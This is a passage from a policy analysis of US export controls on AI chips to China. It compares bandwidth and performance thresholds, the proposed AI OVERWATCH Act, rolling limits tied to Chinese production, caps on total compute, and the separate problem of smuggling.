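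| Restricted | TPP of 21,000; TPP of 1,600 with density of 21; or, for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, any of the three arithmetic conditions above | BIS must refuse |

The density limit of 21 seems to be aimed at half-sized Blackwell chips. An H200 has a density of 19.4 and passes. One of the two dies in a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the main limit, but at around 800 square millimetres its density would be about 22, so it would fail.

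The condition for new chips is meant to stop companies from designing products to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20, but it tests only arithmetic performance. If Nvidia launched an exact copy of the H20 today, its low TPP and density would keep it out of the restricted tier. Khawam's conclusion that "future chips cannot be designed around the rules" is therefore too optimistic. Both the copy and the hypothetical chip would still be covered because of their memory bandwidth, but BIS could license them.

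It is uncertain how much the notice to Congress would restrain BIS. Khawam explains that Congress could block a licence by joint resolution, a procedure borrowed from the law on arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, but none has stopped a sale, since the president can veto them. The procedure has more influence beforehand, because the State Department usually holds back a sale while a senior committee member objects. The Commerce Department may or may not do the same with licences.

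Joining the tests with "or" closes the route Nvidia used for the A800. It also makes the law broader, so the bill adds exclusions. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt at any speed, whereas 3A090 exempts them only below a TPP of 4,800. The bill also exempts central processors, but not network switches. A switch chip that moves 51.2 terabits per second carries 6,400 GB/s in each direction, so it would be covered if its packet-handling circuits count as "digital processing units".

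The bill takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090 as it stood on January 1, 2026. It does not define total DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, although BIS published definitions of both later that month. Unless Congress or BIS adopts those definitions for the bill, a designer could again dispute which links count, as Biren and TSMC did in 2022.

BIS could not change the bill's numbers until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy, and then only with a majority vote of an interagency committee. GAIN AI would have made BIS wait 36 months before adding a parameter. By comparison, Nvidia needed one month to announce a replacement for the A100. The covered tier also includes everything classified under 3A090, which the bill does not freeze. BIS could tighten that entry at any time, but loosening it would not change the bill's numbers.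 BIS could neither tighten nor loosen the restricted tier.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, but the text changed before it entered the defence bill. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) described it as supporting the president's policy, banning the most advanced chips for 18 months and writing the controls of January's H200 rule into law. That could matter a great deal for bandwidth, because the H200 rule's 6,500 GB/s limit only determines how BIS reviews applications for chips already under 3A090. If a law copied that limit and left out the 1,400 GB/s one, the hypothetical chip would still need no licence.

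The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (December 9, 2026) reported that the House's final defence bill included the act and that Congress was likely to pass it within days. The article described a ban of at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell's calibre.

### Limits that rise on a schedule

BIS already raises its transistor limit for foundries by calendar year, and it could do the same for its memory bandwidth limit. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs grew about 33% a year between 2012 and 2022. If the 2025 limit of 1,400 GB/s rose at that rate, it would be about 1,900 GB/s in 2026, 3,300 in 2028 and 4,400 in 2029. Under that schedule, the hypothetical chip would need a licence until 2029.

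Exporters could plan around such a schedule, and officials would not have to defend every increase. But the schedule is a forecast, and the forecasts behind the old computer thresholds were sometimes badly wrong. Huawei's best memory bandwidth is set to triple between 2025 and 2027 with the Ascend 960DT, while the scheduled threshold would rise by less than 80%. Yet raising the threshold faster would be premature if Huawei could not get enough memory to make the 960DT in quantity.

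### Limits tied to other chips

In July 2025, the House Select Committee on China proposed tying the threshold directly to Chinese production, with a benchmark slightly above current Chinese chips. A month later its chairman, John Moolenaar, sent the Commerce Department a fuller version called a rolling technical threshold. According to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, the United States would sell chips marginally better than the best ones China can produce domestically "at scale".

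The idea answers the worry about giving Chinese suppliers a protected market, because a slightly better American chip would always be available. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "at scale". Take "slightly" to mean 10%, and use Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026:

| Chinese benchmark | Estimated output | Resulting bandwidth limit | Hypothetical chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1,760 GB/s | needs a licence |
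| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 3,520 GB/s | needs a licence |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 4,400 GB/s | free to export |

The limit varies by a factor of 2.5 across one company's chips in a single year. The 910C arguably should not count, because it depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If officials compared only arithmetic speed, the hypothetical chip would pass against any of the three chips, since the slowest has a TPP of 8,000.

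Officials would also need reliable production figures, but estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Beijing would also know how the benchmark worked, and could encourage Huawei to exaggerate its output if it wanted better American chips, or to stay quiet if it wanted to keep them out.

The alternative is to set the limit relative to the best American chip, as President Trump did when he suggested selling China a weakened Blackwell chip. Moolenaar's letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, argued against this approach, whether as a 50% cut or as a policy of selling China the fourth-best product. The rule would be easy to apply because American specifications are public, but the limit would rise whenever Nvidia improved its products, even if China had made no progress. For example, half the TPP of a GB200 is 20,000, and half that of a GB300 is 30,000.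 A limit of half the B200's bandwidth would be 4,000 GB/s, which the hypothetical chip passes.

### Measuring performance directly

BIS could instead have a laboratory run standard AI models on each chip and control the chips that run them above a set speed. This would cover chips with fast on-chip memory, such as Groq's. Independent laboratories already test chips under the January 2026 policy, but only to check their specifications.

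The choice of task would decide which chips need a licence. The hypothetical chip would be controlled if the limit were 48 tokens per second for a single user, the most an H100 can reach. It would not be controlled if the limit were based on an H100 serving hundreds of users with short conversations, because it can generate at most about 1,300 tokens per second in total, while an H100 can reach about 14,000. BIS would need at least one test of each kind, again joined by "or", so that a chip exceeding any one limit would be controlled.

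Software is the harder problem, because results depend heavily on it, as Chen's tests showed. BIS could prescribe the software, but a chip that ran it badly might do much better with its maker's own software. BIS could instead calculate the chip's highest possible speed from its data sheet. For one user and a fixed model, however, that calculation divides memory bandwidth by the size of the model, so a limit on the result amounts to a bandwidth limit in different units.

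### Caps on the total

Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so Moolenaar paired his rolling threshold with a cap that would limit China's total AI computing power to 10% of the American level. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China argued that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, would continue to drive progress.

If the United States had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the cap would be 2 million. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone is equivalent to 880,000, and adding the roughly one million smuggled chips implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate would leave almost no room for lawful exports. The cap would also depend on counting smuggled chips and Chinese production, neither of which the United States can limit through licences.

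The January rule sets a looser limit of half of a product's American sales. Khawam puts that at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's production is about equal to the limit. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no fixed cap but would require BIS to certify before each approval that the licence does not harm the American lead in installed processing power.

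A cap would not stop sales of the hypothetical chip until the total was reached. If the cap counted only TPP, it would encourage those sales, because ten or eleven of these chips together have the same TPP as one H100 but twelve times its memory bandwidth. The November 2026 data-centre threshold has the same bias, which a second total for memory bandwidth would correct.

| Proposal | Would it catch the hypothetical chip? |
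|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, April text | licence required, but no automatic refusal |
| 1,400 GB/s limit rising 33% a year | yes, until 2029 |
| 10% above the best Chinese chip | depends on which chip counts |
| Half of a B200 | no |
| Standard workloads | yes for one user, no for a busy service |
| Cap on total TPP | no, and each chip counts as less than a tenth of an H100 |

### Whether to tighten

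FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, considers computing power the main constraint on Chinese AI. It cites Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, who said the American advantage might be "one to two orders of magnitude", and notes that Huawei's chips have lower memory bandwidth and weaker interconnects. That second argument is already weaker, because Huawei's 950DT has caught up with the H20 in memory bandwidth. The shortage of chips is better evidence for tight controls than the specifications of Huawei's chips.

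Some critics want to ban all AI chip sales to China. Khawam quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks no policy can allow sales and still be enforceable and protect national security. A ban would remove the incentive to design a chip for China just under a licensing limit. But it would still need to define an AI chip, and designers would start making chips that fall just outside the definition.

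Nvidia objects that controls help Huawei, and it has support in the White House, where the AI adviser David Sacks also preferred that Chinese AI run on American hardware. In the short run, extra demand does little to raise Huawei's output because memory is scarce. But higher prices bring in money for investment, so Nvidia may be right about the longer run.

But looser controls might not prevent it either. Khawam reports that Beijing has required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones, and quotes Wei Shaojun, the Tsinghua professor, saying China imports chips "to catch up better". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the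 government to study whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American products. Under the April text, BIS would have to refuse all licences for covered chips until two weeks after Congress received the results.

Exporters object to uncertainty as well as to strictness. The chip industry's association, SIA (2025), called parts of the GAIN AI Act "impossible to comply with as a practical matter". Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign customers would offer less for American chips if an American buyer could take over the deal at the last minute. These are good objections to giving American buyers priority, but not to published limits, which are easier to plan for than the unpublished ones of April 2025. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposes putting any chip controls in the defence bill, arguing that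 they would harm the industry. Predictability has a drawback, however, because designers can work towards a threshold that stays fixed for two years.

A more basic problem is that chip specifications may not track military or AI capability, as DeepSeek's results with the H800 and steady gains from software suggest. Specifications also don't show who will use a chip. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who warn that buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. A threshold can still make a given capability more expensive. Reading prompts as fast as one H100 takes more than ten of the hypothetical chips, with more power and more links, but a buyer with enough money and chips can overcome that handicap.

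### Smuggling is a separate failure

A design workaround makes a chip that falls outside the threshold and can be sold lawfully, so a better threshold can stop it. Smugglers and buyers who lie about the end user get chips that the threshold already covers, so changing it does not stop them. The best current estimate, from SemiAnalysis, implies that roughly a million restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, though public trade data support only part of that. According to The Business Times, US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped divert such chips there, which the company denies. A Chinese laboratory training a model on smuggled B200s would not be evidence that a TPP limit of 4,800 was too high. Tightening a threshold may increase smuggling, because it adds to the chips that buyers cannot get lawfully.

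The Chip Security Act, part of the same defence bill, is a separate remedy for this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, such as location-checking software or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that operators could move chips before an audit they expected, so inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice. Faisal reports that Nvidia, on its own initiative, will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for US government audits.
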